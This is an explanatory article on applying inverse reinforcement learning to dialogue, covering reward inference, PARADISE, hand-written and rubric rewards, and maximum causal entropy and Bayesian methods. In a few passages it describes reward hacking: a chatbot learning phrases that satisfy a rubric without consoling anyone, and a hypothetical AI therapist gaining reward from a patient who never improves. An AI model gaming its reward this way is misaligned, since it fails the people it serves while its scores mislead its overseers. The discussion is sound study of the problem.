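# Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Inferring Conversational Goals from Dialogue

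## What does it mean to infer a conversation's goals from its transcript?

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a family of methods for working out what someone was trying to achieve from a record of what they did. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer specifies a reward, which is a numerical score for how well things are going, and a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. IRL starts with the behaviour and infers the reward. Russell (1998) posed the problem in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*, and Ng and Russell (2000) presented three ways of solving it in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*.

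Much of the work since then has dealt with movement, such as the routes taxi drivers choose or how a car should behave in traffic. IRL also has a history in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people want them to. The retrospective *Post-mortem-ing my earliest ML research paper, 7 years later* describes it as one of the techniques that people in the early to mid 2010s expected to use for this. Conversation is a less obvious target than driving, but it suits IRL because people take turns, and each turn changes what can sensibly come next.

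Suppose someone brings a helper a problem, such as a broken router or a quarrel with a sister, and at each turn the helper can either ask a question or give advice. Transcripts record which the helper chose at each turn, but not why. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) tries to infer the reasons from the pattern of choices.

### The parts of the model

The *state*, s, is the model's representation of the conversation so far. A very crude model might record only whether the helper understands the problem yet. The *action*, a, is what the speaker does next, which here is either asking or advising. The *policy*, π(a|s), is the probability of each action in each state. A helper who nearly always asks until the problem is clear and nearly always advises afterwards has a policy, even if they couldn't describe it.

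The modeller chooses how much of the conversation to include in the state, and this choice affects what the model can capture. In *When Chatbots Accommodate*, Chu, Wu and colleagues (2026) fitted a model of this kind to about 47,000 turns of conversation between users and three chatbots: OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and the companion apps Character.AI and Replika. Their state is one of five categories for the user's latest message, such as internal distress or a request for help. Their action is one of seven categories for the chatbot's reply, including advice and follow-up questions. The state omits everything earlier in the conversation. They tested the effect of this omission and found that the category of the chatbot's previous reply helps predict that of its next one, even when the category of the user's latest message is known.

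*Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2025) uses much smaller steps, treating the writing of a reply as the decision process. The state is the text so far, and the action is the next token (a word or piece of a word). Each action adds its token to the text, so the next state within a reply is known exactly. Between turns, the next state is uncertain because it depends on another person. After a question, the person with the problem will probably explain more, but they may lose patience and leave. The model represents this uncertainty with *transition probabilities*, p(s′|s,a), the chance of arriving in state s′ after action a in state s.

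The last ingredient is the *reward function*, r(s,a), a rule that assigns a number to each action in each state. For the helper, it might be high for advice that fits the problem, low for advice given blind, and slightly negative for every question, since questions take up time. The assumption is that the helper pursues the total over the rest of the conversation and not just the reward of the current turn:

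r(s₀,a₀) + β r(s₁,a₁) + β² r(s₂,a₂) + …

The subscripts count turns. The *discount factor* β lies between zero and one and makes later rewards count for less than immediate ones.

Nobody can know this total in advance, so the helper's choice depends on its expected value. The *Q-value*, Q(s,a), is the total future reward the speaker can expect after taking action a in state s and then carrying on in their usual way:

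Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + β Σ p(s′|s,a) V(s′)

Here V(s′) is the expected total reward from state s′ onwards, and the sum Σ runs over every possible next state, weighting each by its probability. When the helper does not yet understand the problem, asking a question brings no immediate reward and may bring a small penalty. Q(s, ask) can still be higher than Q(s, advise), because asking leads to states in which the helper can give good advice.

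### From behaviour back to reward

Russell's version of the IRL problem is to find the reward function that someone is optimising, given measurements of their behaviour over time in a variety of circumstances, a record of what they could perceive, and a model of their surroundings. In a conversation, the surroundings are mostly the other speaker, so the model must include how that person tends to respond.

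The definition includes a model of how the conversation moves because different goals can produce similar transcripts. For example, a helper may ask questions because they value asking, say because they think people like to be heard, or only because questions lead to better advice. To work out how much of the reward comes from asking and how much from what follows, IRL needs some idea of how questions affect the conversation. Even then, the answer may depend on further assumptions about the reward.

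Behaviour also has to depend on reward in some definite way, or nothing follows from it. Ng and Russell started from optimal behaviour: the speaker always takes the action with the highest Q. Real helpers do not fit this. Two of them in the same state do different things, and so does one of them on different days. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of IRL alongside its counterpart in economics, point out that a model with a single best action per state cannot explain such variation. Most current work therefore assumes something weaker, which often goes by the name of noisy rationality. People choose better actions more often, but not always:

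π(a|s) ∝ exp Q(s,a)

The sign ∝ means "proportional to", and exp is the exponential function, which turns any number into a positive one and larger numbers into much larger ones. Dividing by the sum over all available actions makes the probabilities add up to one. With only two actions the formula rearranges into something easier to read:

log [π(ask|s) / π(advise|s)] = Q(s, ask) − Q(s, advise)

The formula gives asking and advising similar Q-values in a state where the helper does both about equally often, and very different Q-values where the helper almost always asks. IRL tries to recover r from these differences and the transition probabilities. Many versions also divide Q by a constant σ that sets how noisy the choices are. As σ approaches zero, the helper almost always takes the best action, and as σ grows, the choice becomes closer to uniformly random.

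Economics and machine learning explain the noise in the formula differently. Economists assume that the helper always takes the best action, but partly for reasons the observer cannot see. If those unseen reasons vary from turn to turn according to a Gumbel (or extreme value) probability distribution, the formula follows exactly. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe the version more common in machine learning, where the speaker maximises reward plus a bonus for randomising. The bonus lets an algorithm treat poor choices as random mistakes. (Strictly, Q must then also include future bonuses or, in the economists' version, future unseen reasons.) Rawat and Rust doubt that people care about randomness for its own sake. The economists' reading seems more natural for conversation, since a transcript leaves out tone of voice,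 facial expression and whatever the speakers remember about each other.

On either reading, "better" means better by the speaker's own standards. The reading that appeals to mistakes also requires them to be random, because a helper who misjudges the same kind of problem in the same way every time will appear to have wanted the result.

According to the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), IRL represents the reward as a formula with adjustable parameters and looks for the values that best explain the recorded behaviour. There may be many such values. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch report in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that Russell observed in 1998 that even perfect information about optimal behaviour does not single out one reward.

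### Copying, comparing and asking

IRL is easy to confuse with imitation learning, which also starts from recorded behaviour. The simplest form of imitation learning, *behaviour cloning*, copies the helper's habits by finding the policy that makes the recorded actions most probable. It does this by maximising the average of log π(a|s) over all state-action pairs in the data. It uses no reward or transition probabilities, and it does not assume that the helper had a goal.

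A policy that simply copies the helper may be enough to predict the helper's next move in familiar circumstances. Chu and colleagues compared their IRL policy with smoothed counts of how often each reply follows each kind of message. On held-out conversations, the two did about equally well overall, but the IRL policy did better in rare states, where there is little to count. This advantage is real but modest, so the case for IRL has to rest mainly on the uses of the inferred reward.

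One use of an inferred reward function is that people can read it. Ng and Russell called the reward function "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task" (quoted in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*). If a helper's reward consists of a weight on advice that fits and a weight on the other person's time, a supervisor can look at the two weights and object to them. This benefit depends on the reward being small. Rawat and Rust describe a reward for route preferences, estimated from 110 million Google Maps trips, that has 360 million parameters. It improved the routes, but it is too large for a person to read.

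One can also use the reward where the old habits no longer apply. Suppose the service introduces a form, so that people now arrive with a full written account of the problem. A copy of the helper's policy has no examples of this state, so it can only do what the helper did in the most similar recorded state. That is probably the start of a conversation, where the helper asks a question. With a reward, one can work out what the helper would do in the new state. If the helper asked questions only in order to give good advice, the helper should now skip them.

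Rawat and Rust illustrate the same approach with car taxes. Denmark has long taxed new cars very heavily, with so little variation that past behaviour alone could not show what a lower tax would do. Gillingham and colleagues estimated what Danish car owners wanted from their choices under the high tax, then computed what those owners would do under other rates. They could also estimate whether people would be better off, which a summary of behaviour does not show. But such predictions depend on inferring the right reward. If the helper valued asking questions for its own sake, the questions would continue after the form arrived, and the old transcripts might fit that explanation just as well.

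A reward can also be learned from ratings or comparisons. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way of training chatbots, people look at two replies and say which is better. *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (2025) distinguishes the two methods by their data, with IRL learning from demonstrations and the other method from preference feedback. In the helper's case, a researcher using IRL would watch them work, while one using comparisons would show an onlooker pairs of replies the helper might have given. With comparisons, the researcher can choose what to ask about, including situations that never came up in the transcripts, and Gleave and Toyer note that this can avoid some of the uncertainty about which reward is right. However, comparisons require more mental effort from the people who answer.

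It is often sensible to ask the helper what they are trying to do, even when using IRL. They can probably name the things they care about, such as understanding the problem and not wasting anyone's time, but they would find it harder to say how much time a given gain in understanding is worth. With each question, the helper uses some time to gain some understanding, so a long enough record of questions contains information about that tradeoff, provided the assumptions hold.

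### Whose goals?

"The goals of a conversation" can refer to three different things, and a method that finds one does not necessarily find the others.

Inferring a conversation's goals can mean working out what one speaker wants from one conversation. Someone asking for help with a router may want it fixed, or may mostly want to hear that they didn't break it. The only evidence is a handful of turns, so methods usually rely on a list of candidate goals. *Rational Inverse Reasoning* (2025) distinguishes several relatives of IRL, including inverse planning, which treats behaviour as the output of a roughly rational planner and infers the intention behind it, and plan recognition, which picks from a set of possible goals. An example in dialogue is the GOOD algorithm in *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (2025). It keeps a set of candidate goals for a user and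 repeatedly has a language model compare two of them using the transcript. It records each candidate's wins and losses, and treats a candidate as certain once its estimated win rate is high enough and the spread of that estimate is small enough. IRL can also be used this way if the candidates are reward functions, but a single conversation provides little data for it.

The phrase can also mean the general objective behind a speaker's habits, such as what this helper is trying to achieve across hundreds of conversations with different people. IRL is best suited to inferring this kind of goal, because pooling conversations provides enough choices to work with. Chu and colleagues use the term "effective reward" for the reward that best explains a chatbot's behaviour as users encounter it. They do not present it as the objective the company trained for, and they limit their claims to how the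 systems respond, not why. Because they pool Character.AI conversations involving 112 different characters, the objective they infer for that platform is an average that may not describe any one of them.

"Goal" can also refer to the quality of the conversation, meaning how well it served the people in it. Someone has to judge that at a particular time. The person with the router might be pleased when the chat ends and furious the next morning when the connection drops again. The helper's choices do not show how that person will judge the conversation. If the helper mainly wants to get home early, they will give quick advice and ask few questions. IRL will then infer a preference for short conversations, which is correct about the helper but a poor guide to helping.

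Inferring quality from a speaker's objective requires a further assumption that the speaker was trying to make the conversation go well for the other person and was reasonably good at it. Ng and Russell gave two uses for IRL, acquiring skilled behaviour and finding out what reward a natural system is optimising. Only the first needs this assumption, which people usually make when they choose the experts. If a service trains a chatbot on transcripts from its best helpers, someone has judged which helpers are best before any algorithm runs, perhaps from customer ratings or a manager's opinion.

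Applying IRL to both speakers would still require such a judgement. The person with the problem also has a policy, so one could infer a reward for each speaker. But the noisy-rationality formula measures each speaker's reward relative to the noise in that speaker's own choices, so the two rewards have no common unit. To add them together, someone would have to decide how much the helper's time matters relative to fixing the other person's router.

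## Why not write the reward for a good conversation by hand?

If someone has to judge what makes a conversation good anyway, it seems simpler for a designer to write that judgement down as a reward function than to infer it from transcripts. In this *hand-specified reward*, the designer chooses what counts and how much. This works well in some domains. *Reward Learning*, a set of lecture notes (Van Roy, 2025), gives the example of chess, where a reward of 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for every other position captures what a player wants. The goal is already known, so the designer doesn't need to infer it from expert games.

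Some conversations are nearly as simple. Someone who phones a restaurant to book a table usually knows what they want and would like to get it quickly.

### Success minus length

The usual reward for a booking system is a large bonus for completing the task and a small penalty for every turn. In *Reinforcement Learning for Spoken Dialogue Systems*, Paek (2006) described this as typical practice and said it often includes a large penalty for failure.

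Suppose the bonus is 20, each turn costs 1, and a failed booking earns nothing. A system that reads every detail back to the caller takes 10 turns and gets the booking right 95% of the time. A system that skips the checks takes 6 turns but gets only 70% of bookings right. Their expected rewards are:

with checks: 0.95 × 20 − 10 = 9

without checks: 0.70 × 20 − 6 = 8

So the checks are barely worth the time. An extra turn is generally worthwhile if it raises the chance of success by more than five percentage points (1/20). This is a sensible way to run a booking line, because the designer decides how much time a gain in accuracy is worth, and the system learns through reinforcement learning which details to check, which the designer probably doesn't know.

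The same formula can also score a tutoring conversation. Suppose a pupil wants to know why ¾ ÷ ½ comes to 1½. One tutor explains the rule in two turns, the pupil writes down the answer, and the formula gives 20 − 2 = 18. Another tutor asks what the pupil tried, discovers that they think dividing always makes a number smaller, and works through it with them in twelve turns, for a score of 20 − 12 = 8. If quality means whether the pupil can solve a similar problem alone a week later, the second conversation may well be better, but the formula doesn't include that outcome.

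Consoling someone is even harder to score this way. It isn't clear what would count as completing the task, and the conversation ends soonest if the grieving person gives up on it. Rewarding length instead of penalizing it would be no better, since a tutor can also waste a pupil's time.

Rojas-Barahona and Cerisara (2014) ran into this problem in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Modeling Conversational Agents in a Virtual Environment*, with a training game in which characters in a factory help players build a joystick. Penalizing long conversations made little sense because players might talk to the characters for fun as well as to ask for help. Rojas-Barahona and Cerisara note that a tutoring system could use how much the student learns as its reward, but that even tutors usually find it difficult to write down a formula for being a good tutor.

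### Letting users set the weights

A designer can also choose the terms of the formula and leave the weights to the users. Walker, Litman and colleagues, in *PARADISE*, proposed a way of doing this in 1997 for spoken dialogue systems such as train timetable services. Their formula for the performance of a system in a conversation is:

Performance = α N(κ) − Σ wᵢ N(cᵢ)

Here κ measures success as the proportion of necessary details, such as the departure city and time, that the system and the user convey correctly, corrected for chance agreement. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance agreement gives 0. Each cᵢ is a cost, such as the total number of utterances or the number that repair misunderstandings. N subtracts each measure's average and divides by its standard deviation, so that the formula can add measures with different scales.

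To find the weights α and wᵢ, the researchers have people talk to the system and then rate their satisfaction in a survey. These ratings serve as the measure of quality, and linear regression finds the weights that best predict them from κ and the costs.

Walker and colleagues illustrate the method with invented data on sixteen conversations with two timetable systems. System A succeeds more often but needs many more utterances and repairs. The regression gives success a weight of 0.40 and repairs a weight of 0.78, so system B scores higher. The formula omits the number of utterances because that number has a correlation of 0.91 with the number of repairs. A regression can hardly separate the effects of two such closely correlated measures on satisfaction. This matters little for predicting satisfaction with the same systems, but it is a serious problem for a reward, because a new system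 might have long conversations with no repairs.

Researchers later used PARADISE scores as rewards. El Asri, Laroche and Pietquin (2012), in *Reward Function Learning for Dialogue Management*, list two such projects and cite Lars Bo Larsen's 2003 objection that the linear form had no theoretical or experimental grounding. In a linear formula, ten extra turns lower the score by the same amount whether the caller gets a ticket or not. Real callers might well resent a long call only when it fails.

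Walker and colleagues added the terms up based on an assumption they had not yet tested. In a footnote, they wrote that success and the costs appeared to be independent in the sense that decision theory requires, which roughly means that how much people care about one does not depend on the level of the others. They acknowledged that later data might show otherwise, and that the formula might then need extra terms for combinations of these factors.

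Larsen had tried the method himself in his thesis, *On the Usability of Spoken Dialogue Systems* (Larsen, 2003), which applied PARADISE to a Danish telephone banking service and found that speech recognition accuracy and task success together explained 51% of the variation in users' attitudes. This is respectable for two measures, although *Pragmatic Usage of Linear Regression Models for the Prediction of User Judgments* (Engelbrecht and Möller, 2007) describes the accuracy of such predictions as usually rather low. The result doesn't settle whether the relationship is linear, since a straight line can explain half the variation in a curved one. The survey answers are a problem too, because *Assessment of spoken dialogue system usability* (Larsen, 2003) found that researchers mostly put such questionnaires together ad hoc and rarely validated them.

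PARADISE is now mainly a baseline for newer methods, according to the review *Task-oriented Dialogue Systems* (2021), partly because modern chatbots are too complex for it.

### Where the formulas go wrong

Hand-written formulas go wrong in several separate ways, and fixing one often leaves the others in place.

A formula can omit something that matters. In *PARADISE-style Evaluation of a Human-Human Library Corpus*, Passonneau, Alvarado and colleagues applied the method to conversations between librarians and library users, and found that success and costs alone did not predict satisfaction well. It helped to include how often the two people talked over each other while chatting about something other than the books, presumably because this reflects rapport. Few designers would have thought to include that. Walker and colleagues point out a plainer omission in their own measure, which gives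 a system no extra credit for suggesting an express train over a slow one. Designers can add terms, and some have used sentiment, laughter or length, but they have to be able to measure each one. IRL can also miss something that matters when a modeller chooses the features that define the reward, because it learns weights, which may be zero, only for those features.

The weights can also be arbitrary. In the booking example, if the bonus for success drops from 20 to 10, the system with checks earns 0.95 × 10 − 10 = −0.5 and the one without them earns 0.70 × 10 − 6 = 1, so their ranking reverses. This happens at a bonus of 16, and the designer can't tell from the booking task whether the bonus should be above or below that. In 2006, nine years after PARADISE, Paek complained that the reward function "is almost always set by intuition, not data". Rojas-Barahona and Cerisara quote almost the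 same words from Paek and Pieraccini's 2008 article, *Automating spoken dialogue management design using machine learning*, which looked at the problem from an industry perspective. In the 2006 paper, Paek added that a system's behaviour is very sensitive to these numbers. A developer who wants to change one odd response may have to adjust a reward that affects every other response, and Paek suspected that many developers would be better off writing rules they understood.

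Regression on user ratings improves on setting the weights by hand, as does inferring them from what skilled speakers do. But both methods usually produce one set of weights, and the right weights may change with context. Paek gives the example of an airline's booking system that starts by keeping the conversation short, which suits most callers. Once it becomes clear that a caller is only exploring prices for a holiday, a longer conversation is good. The designer could make the reward depend on the type of caller, or train a separate policy for each type, but the system must then track which type it is probably talking to, which increases the number of states.

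Some evidence suggests that this is a practical problem. The *Survey on Evaluation Methods for Dialogue Systems* (2019) describes tests of PARADISE on three systems, for email, voice dialling and train schedules. PARADISE's predictions were much better on the train-schedule data than on the voice-dialling data, and it could not distinguish between groups of users. Walker and colleagues had themselves warned against applying a fitted formula to other systems or tasks.

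### Rewarding politeness

The remaining failure is less obvious and can occur even when every term in the formula is something people are right to care about. A designer notices that good helpers are polite and adds a bonus for politeness. Suppose politeness matters in this service only because people who feel respected explain their problem more fully. Politeness is then a means to fixing the router, but the bonus rewards it as if it were part of the goal.

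This might seem harmless, since it encourages something useful. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, show that it can be disastrous. They start from a true reward r, which covers only what the person wants for its own sake, and the value V of each state, assuming the best possible behaviour from there on. (This V counts future reward above or below the long-run average, instead of discounting it.) A designer's reward r̂ confuses means with ends to degree λ if, apart from a change of scale and an added constant,

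r̂ = (1 − λ) r + λ V

where λ is above zero and at most one. When λ is small, r̂ is almost entirely the true reward, with a little of the value mixed in.

Their example has three states, which translate easily into a helpline. In the first, the helper waits for a caller, and the reward is 0. In the second, the helper and a caller exchange courtesies, which takes a turn and has a reward of −1. From there, the helper can either fix the problem or exchange more courtesies. In the third, the helper fixes the problem and receives a large reward M. Then the caller leaves and the helper waits again.

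Suppose M is 100 and the chance of a new call is 1% per turn. A helper who is briefly polite and then fixes the problem has a cycle of about 102 turns, with 100 spent waiting, one on courtesy and one on the fix. Each cycle earns 99, or about 0.97 per turn, which is the best possible rate. If the designer changes the reward for courtesy from −1 to +4, the same behaviour earns 104 per cycle, or about 1.02 per turn. But a helper who keeps exchanging courtesies with the first caller and never fixes the router earns 4 per turn. Under the true reward, that helper earns −1 per turn, the worst possible result.

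A bonus of 4, though small next to 100, is enough to make endless courtesy the best policy under r̂. It corresponds to a λ of about 0.05 in the definition, and in this example anything much above 0.02 has the same effect. Marklund and colleagues prove the general version for their three states. However small the degree of confusion, the policy that maximises r̂ is the worst policy under r if M is large enough and new callers are rare enough.

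The proof covers only this example, and real callers hang up. According to the paper, similar trouble is likely when the real goal is valuable but can't be reached often, and the steps towards it are easy to repeat but have little or no value by themselves. Many helping conversations are like this, because they end when they succeed. The paper's example is a hypothetical AI therapist for people with obsessive compulsive disorder, whose treatment involves resisting a compulsion, such as handwashing, for longer and longer periods. If the therapist is also rewarded for short periods of resistance, it can keep collecting that reward from a patient who never progresses, whereas the reward stops when a cured patient leaves. The same pattern has appeared in simpler experiments. In 1998 Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a simulated cyclist for moving closer to a destination, and it learned to ride in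 circles.

El Asri and colleagues reward progress safely by using a 1999 result from Ng, Harada and Russell. The designer gives each state a score and rewards the helper only for the change in (discounted) score from one state to the next. The helper gains a bonus on reaching the courteous state, gets nothing for staying there, and loses the bonus if it goes backwards. Such a bonus can speed up learning without changing which policy is best. For the same reason, a designer cannot use it to treat politeness as worth something in itself.

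Politeness may be a goal in itself, since many people want courteous treatment even from someone who can't fix their router. A designer who writes the reward by hand has to decide how much of the politeness in good conversations is there for its own sake, and can't tell just from observing that good helpers are polite.

Learning the reward does not automatically prevent this confusion either. Marklund and colleagues also analyse a common way of learning from comparisons, in which the algorithm assumes that people judge a stretch of behaviour only by the rewards within it. If people comparing single steps also consider where those steps lead, the algorithm recovers V, up to a constant, instead of r, which is the confusion at its maximum, with λ equal to one. IRL can at least try to separate r from V by using its model of how conversations unfold.

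### Rules and rubrics

Most of the rewards so far use quantities that a computer could count in the 1990s. A language model can now check a transcript against a sentence of ordinary English, such as "the tutor found out what the pupil had misunderstood before explaining", so writing the reward by hand is a much stronger option than it was for Paek.

An early example is Sparrow, a chatbot that DeepMind described in 2022. Its designers wrote 23 rules, including one against pretending to be human. They asked people to try to make the chatbot break a rule and to judge whether it had. They used these judgements to train a model to estimate whether a reply broke a given rule. In reinforcement learning, they used this model's scores together with a separate score for which replies people preferred. Constitutional AI, which Anthropic published the same year, uses an AI for more of the judging. Van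 Roy summarises it as people identifying the principles behind their choices and an AI giving feedback on how well behaviour follows them.

Rules like these apply to every conversation. The rubric-based rewards of 2025 and 2026 often have criteria for one particular request. For HealthBench, a 2025 test from OpenAI, doctors wrote separate criteria for each of 5,000 health conversations and gave each criterion between −10 and 10 points. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), by Gunjal and colleagues, turned lists of this kind into a training signal:

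r = Σ wⱼ cⱼ / Σ wⱼ

Here cⱼ is 1 if a language model judges that the reply meets criterion j and 0 if not, and wⱼ is the weight of that criterion. This is a weighted sum, as in PARADISE, but it uses written criteria instead of counts. Gunjal and colleagues also tried giving the judge the whole list of criteria and asking for one overall score, which worked better than adding up fixed weights.

Omitted considerations are easy to add to a rubric, because each takes only a sentence rather than a new way to measure it. Rubrics also solve much of the problem of context, because they can differ between conversations. A rubric for a bereaved person can reward letting them talk before suggesting anything, which a rubric for a restaurant booking can leave out. If a criterion earns points only once per conversation, the helper gains nothing by repeating courtesies.

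The weights are still a matter of judgement, whether the designer lists them or the writer of the judge's instructions leaves them unstated. The confusion of means and ends also remains, though it is milder, because most things a judge can check in a reply are means. A reply can earn points for "acknowledges the person's feelings" whether or not the person feels any better, so a chatbot can learn a phrase that scores well without consoling anyone. This is an example of *reward hacking*, which means raising the measured reward without achieving what it was meant to measure. A rubric could ask about the outcome instead, but then someone has to find out what happened to the person afterwards, and decide whether to ask them that evening or a month later.

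Designers also have to choose whose criteria to use and what to do when two conflict. A tutor could easily write "let the pupil try first" and "don't keep the pupil longer than necessary", but would find it much harder to decide how many points each should get when the pupil is close to understanding and has to catch a bus in five minutes.

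## How is a reward recovered from labelled dialogues?

A tutor who can't say how much weight each criterion deserves still has to decide what to do when a pupil is close to understanding but has to leave soon. A few hundred such decisions contain information about the weights. The earlier IRL algorithms estimate the weights from labelled dialogues, which are transcripts in which a person or a program has reduced each turn to a state and an action from short lists.

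The example of the helper who can only ask or advise is small enough to solve by hand. Suppose every conversation starts with an unclear problem. The first question makes the problem clear, later questions leave it clear, and advice ends the conversation. In the transcripts, the helper asks 80% of the time when the problem is unclear and advises 90% of the time when it is clear.

So over 100 conversations, the helper gives blind advice in 20 and fitting advice in the other 80. In those 80, it also asks a total of about nine needless questions, because it asks an average of 0.1/0.9 per clear problem.

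### What the algorithms need

Every algorithm described here needs the transcripts, a list of things the reward might depend on, and the transition probabilities, including those for the other speaker's responses. It also needs a way to compute how someone would behave under any given reward, because each algorithm works by trying a reward, computing the resulting behaviour and comparing it with the transcripts.

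### Matching averages

Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assume that the reward is a weighted sum of features. A speaker's expected total reward then depends only on the weights and on the speaker's *feature averages*, meaning how much of each feature a conversation contains on average. A program that matches an expert's feature averages therefore has the same expected reward as the expert, even if the expert's weights are unknown.

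Take two features, advice that fits and blind advice. The helper's averages are (0.8, 0.2). Ignoring discounting, the algorithm runs as follows:

1. Pick any policy and compute its averages. A policy of always advising at once has averages of (0, 1).
2. Find the weights under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the largest margin. To stop the weights growing without limit, their squares may add up to at most 1. Here they are 0.71 for advice that fits and −0.71 for blind advice, and the margin is 1.13.
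3. Stop if the margin is smaller than some tolerance ε.
4. Otherwise, use reinforcement learning to find the best policy for these weights. Here it is to ask once and then advise.
5. Compute the averages of this policy, which are (1, 0), and return to step 2.

On the second pass, no weights put the helper ahead of both policies. One policy gives more blind advice than the helper and the other gives less, so any weights that rank the helper above one rank it below the other. The largest margin is therefore zero, and the algorithm stops. It returns the collection of policies, which can be mixed. A program that asks first in 80% of conversations and advises at once in the other 20% has averages of exactly (0.8, 0.2).

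The final weights, however, are useless for describing the helper. The margin is zero only when the two weights are equal, so the last reward gives the same score to advice that fits and advice given blind. Abbeel and Ng acknowledge that their algorithm need not recover the true reward. They guarantee performance, which may be what someone building a chatbot wants, but that doesn't help a supervisor who wants to know what the helper cares about.

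The guarantee also covers only the listed features. The mixed program never asks a needless question, although the helper sometimes does. If the helper's reward includes something the features miss, the program can do worse than the helper by an amount proportional to the size of the missing part.

Abbeel and Ng also work out how many demonstrations are enough. With k features, a discount factor β and a tolerance ε, the following number gives a chance of failure of at most δ:

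m = 2k log(2k/δ) / (ε(1 − β))²

This comes to about 12,000 conversations for ten features, a β of 0.9, a 5% chance of failure and a tolerance of 1 on a scale where no conversation can score more than 10. That is a worst-case figure, and fewer may be enough in practice.

### Maximum causal entropy

Many policies can match the same averages. For example, a helper who asks fifty needless questions before each piece of fitting advice also scores (0.8, 0.2). In *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010) choose the most random matching policy, to avoid attributing to the speaker any regularity that the averages don't require. They measure randomness by the *causal entropy*, the expected sum of −log π(a|s) over the turns. They prove that this choice also minimises the worst-case error in predicting the speaker's actions, among predictions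 that rely on the same averages.

The solution is the noisy-rationality formula, with one weight for each feature. Q has the same definition as before, but V now includes the bonus for randomising, which makes it larger than the expected reward:

V(s) = log Σ exp Q(s,a)

The sum runs over actions, and the probability of each action is exp(Q(s,a) − V(s)). The algorithm to find the weights is short:

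1. Guess the weights.
2. Compute Q and V, working backwards from the end of the conversation, and from them the policy.
3. Run the policy forwards and compute its feature averages.
4. Raise the weight of each feature that is more common in the transcripts than under the policy, lower the weight of each that is less common, and make each change proportional to the gap.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the gaps close.

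Ziebart and colleagues show that these adjustments lead to the best weights and can't get stuck at a local optimum. Gleave and Toyer show that the same weights also make the recorded actions as probable as possible. This second justification lets a modeller replace the weighted sum with something more flexible, such as a neural network, for which the argument from matching averages no longer holds.

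For the helper, the features are fitting advice and needless questions, and the reward for asking or advising when the problem is unclear is fixed at 0. There is no discounting, so β is 1. Suppose the first guess at the weights is 0 for fitting advice and −0.69 for a needless question. The resulting policy asks two thirds of the time when the problem is unclear and advises half the time when it is clear. In 100 conversations, it gives fitting advice 67 times and asks 67 needless questions. The transcripts contain 80 instances of fitting advice and about 9 needless questions, so the next guess has a somewhat higher weight for fitting advice and a much lower one for needless questions.

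The process converges to a reward of ln 3.6 (about 1.28) for advice on a clear problem and ln 0.1 (about −2.30) for a needless question.

To check this, start with the clear state. Advice ends the conversation, so Q(clear, advise) is just ln 3.6. A needless question incurs its penalty and leaves the problem clear, so Q(clear, ask) is ln 0.1 + V(clear). Write x for exp V(clear). The formula for V then gives

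x = 3.6 + 0.1x

so x is 4. The probability of advising is 3.6/4 = 0.9, as in the transcripts, and the probability of another question is 0.1 × 4/4 = 0.1.

In the unclear state, asking a question has zero reward but leads to the clear state, so Q(unclear, ask) = V(clear) = ln 4. Giving advice in this state also has zero reward and ends the conversation, so its Q is 0. The exponentials of these two values are 4 and 1, so the probability of asking is 4/(4 + 1) = 0.8.

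So the helper asks four times out of five even though asking has no reward of its own. The value of asking, ln 4 or about 1.39, comes entirely from what it makes possible. About 1.03 of that is expected reward, and the other 0.36 is the bonus for randomising. However, the zero rewards in the unclear state are an assumption, and other values there can fit both percentages equally well.

### The other speaker

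The check relied on callers always answering the helper's question. Suppose half of them hang up when the helper asks about an unclear problem, and that a hang-up has a value of 0. Then Q(unclear, ask) is only half of V(clear). A helper who still asks 80% of the time must value fitting advice at ln 14.4, or about 2.67, to offset the risk of losing the caller. A modeller who wrongly assumed that everyone answers would infer 1.28 from the same percentages.

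The usual way to estimate the other speaker's responses is to count them in the transcripts. This works if that speaker keeps responding in the same way, but in many conversations each speaker adapts to the other. Ziebart and colleagues consider several agents who take turns and whose goals are all unknown. They infer one agent's reward at a time, holding their current estimates of the others' rewards fixed, and cycle through the agents repeatedly. They accept that this may not find the best overall solution.

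"Causal" means that each action may depend only on what has happened so far, not on how the other person is about to respond. An earlier method, maximum entropy IRL, weights each complete conversation by the exponential of its total reward. This works when each action has only one possible result. Gleave and Toyer warn that extending the method to uncertain results by multiplying each weight by the probabilities of those results makes the speaker appear to seek risk.

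The choice of formula can greatly change the helper's behaviour. Suppose the helper can make a joke that one caller in ten loves, for a reward of 5, and the rest resent, for a reward of −5. Skipping the joke gives a reward of 0. The joke's average reward is −4, so under the causal formula the helper makes it about 2% of the time. Under the extended older formula, the helper makes it 94% of the time, because the rare success gets a weight of 0.1 × e⁵, or about 15, against 1 for skipping the joke. The helper then behaves as if they could choose the caller's reaction.

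Researchers still use maximum causal entropy. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (2026) extends it to very large populations of interacting agents, and Chu and colleagues used it in their study of companion chatbots.

### Bayesian IRL

The algorithm above gives a single reward, however few transcripts it has. Bayesian IRL, which Ramachandran and Amir introduced in 2007, instead assigns a probability to every candidate reward. Suppose the helper faces a clear problem only ten times in the transcripts and gives advice in nine of them. The most natural estimate of the reward for a needless question is still −2.30. But if we assume beforehand that every rate of advising is equally likely, the 95% range for that reward runs from about −0.9 to −3.8. If the helper gave advice 900 times out of 1,000, the range narrows to about −2.1 to −2.5.

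The method needs two extra inputs. One is a *prior*, P(R), which gives the probability of each reward R before anyone looks at the transcripts. The other is a number α for how reliably the expert chooses good actions. The probability of a reward after seeing the recorded choices O, called the *posterior*, is then

P(R|O) ∝ P(R) exp(α Σ Q*(sᵢ,aᵢ))

where Q* is the value of each recorded action under R if the expert acts optimally from then on. A reward becomes more probable when the recorded choices are good ones by its standards.

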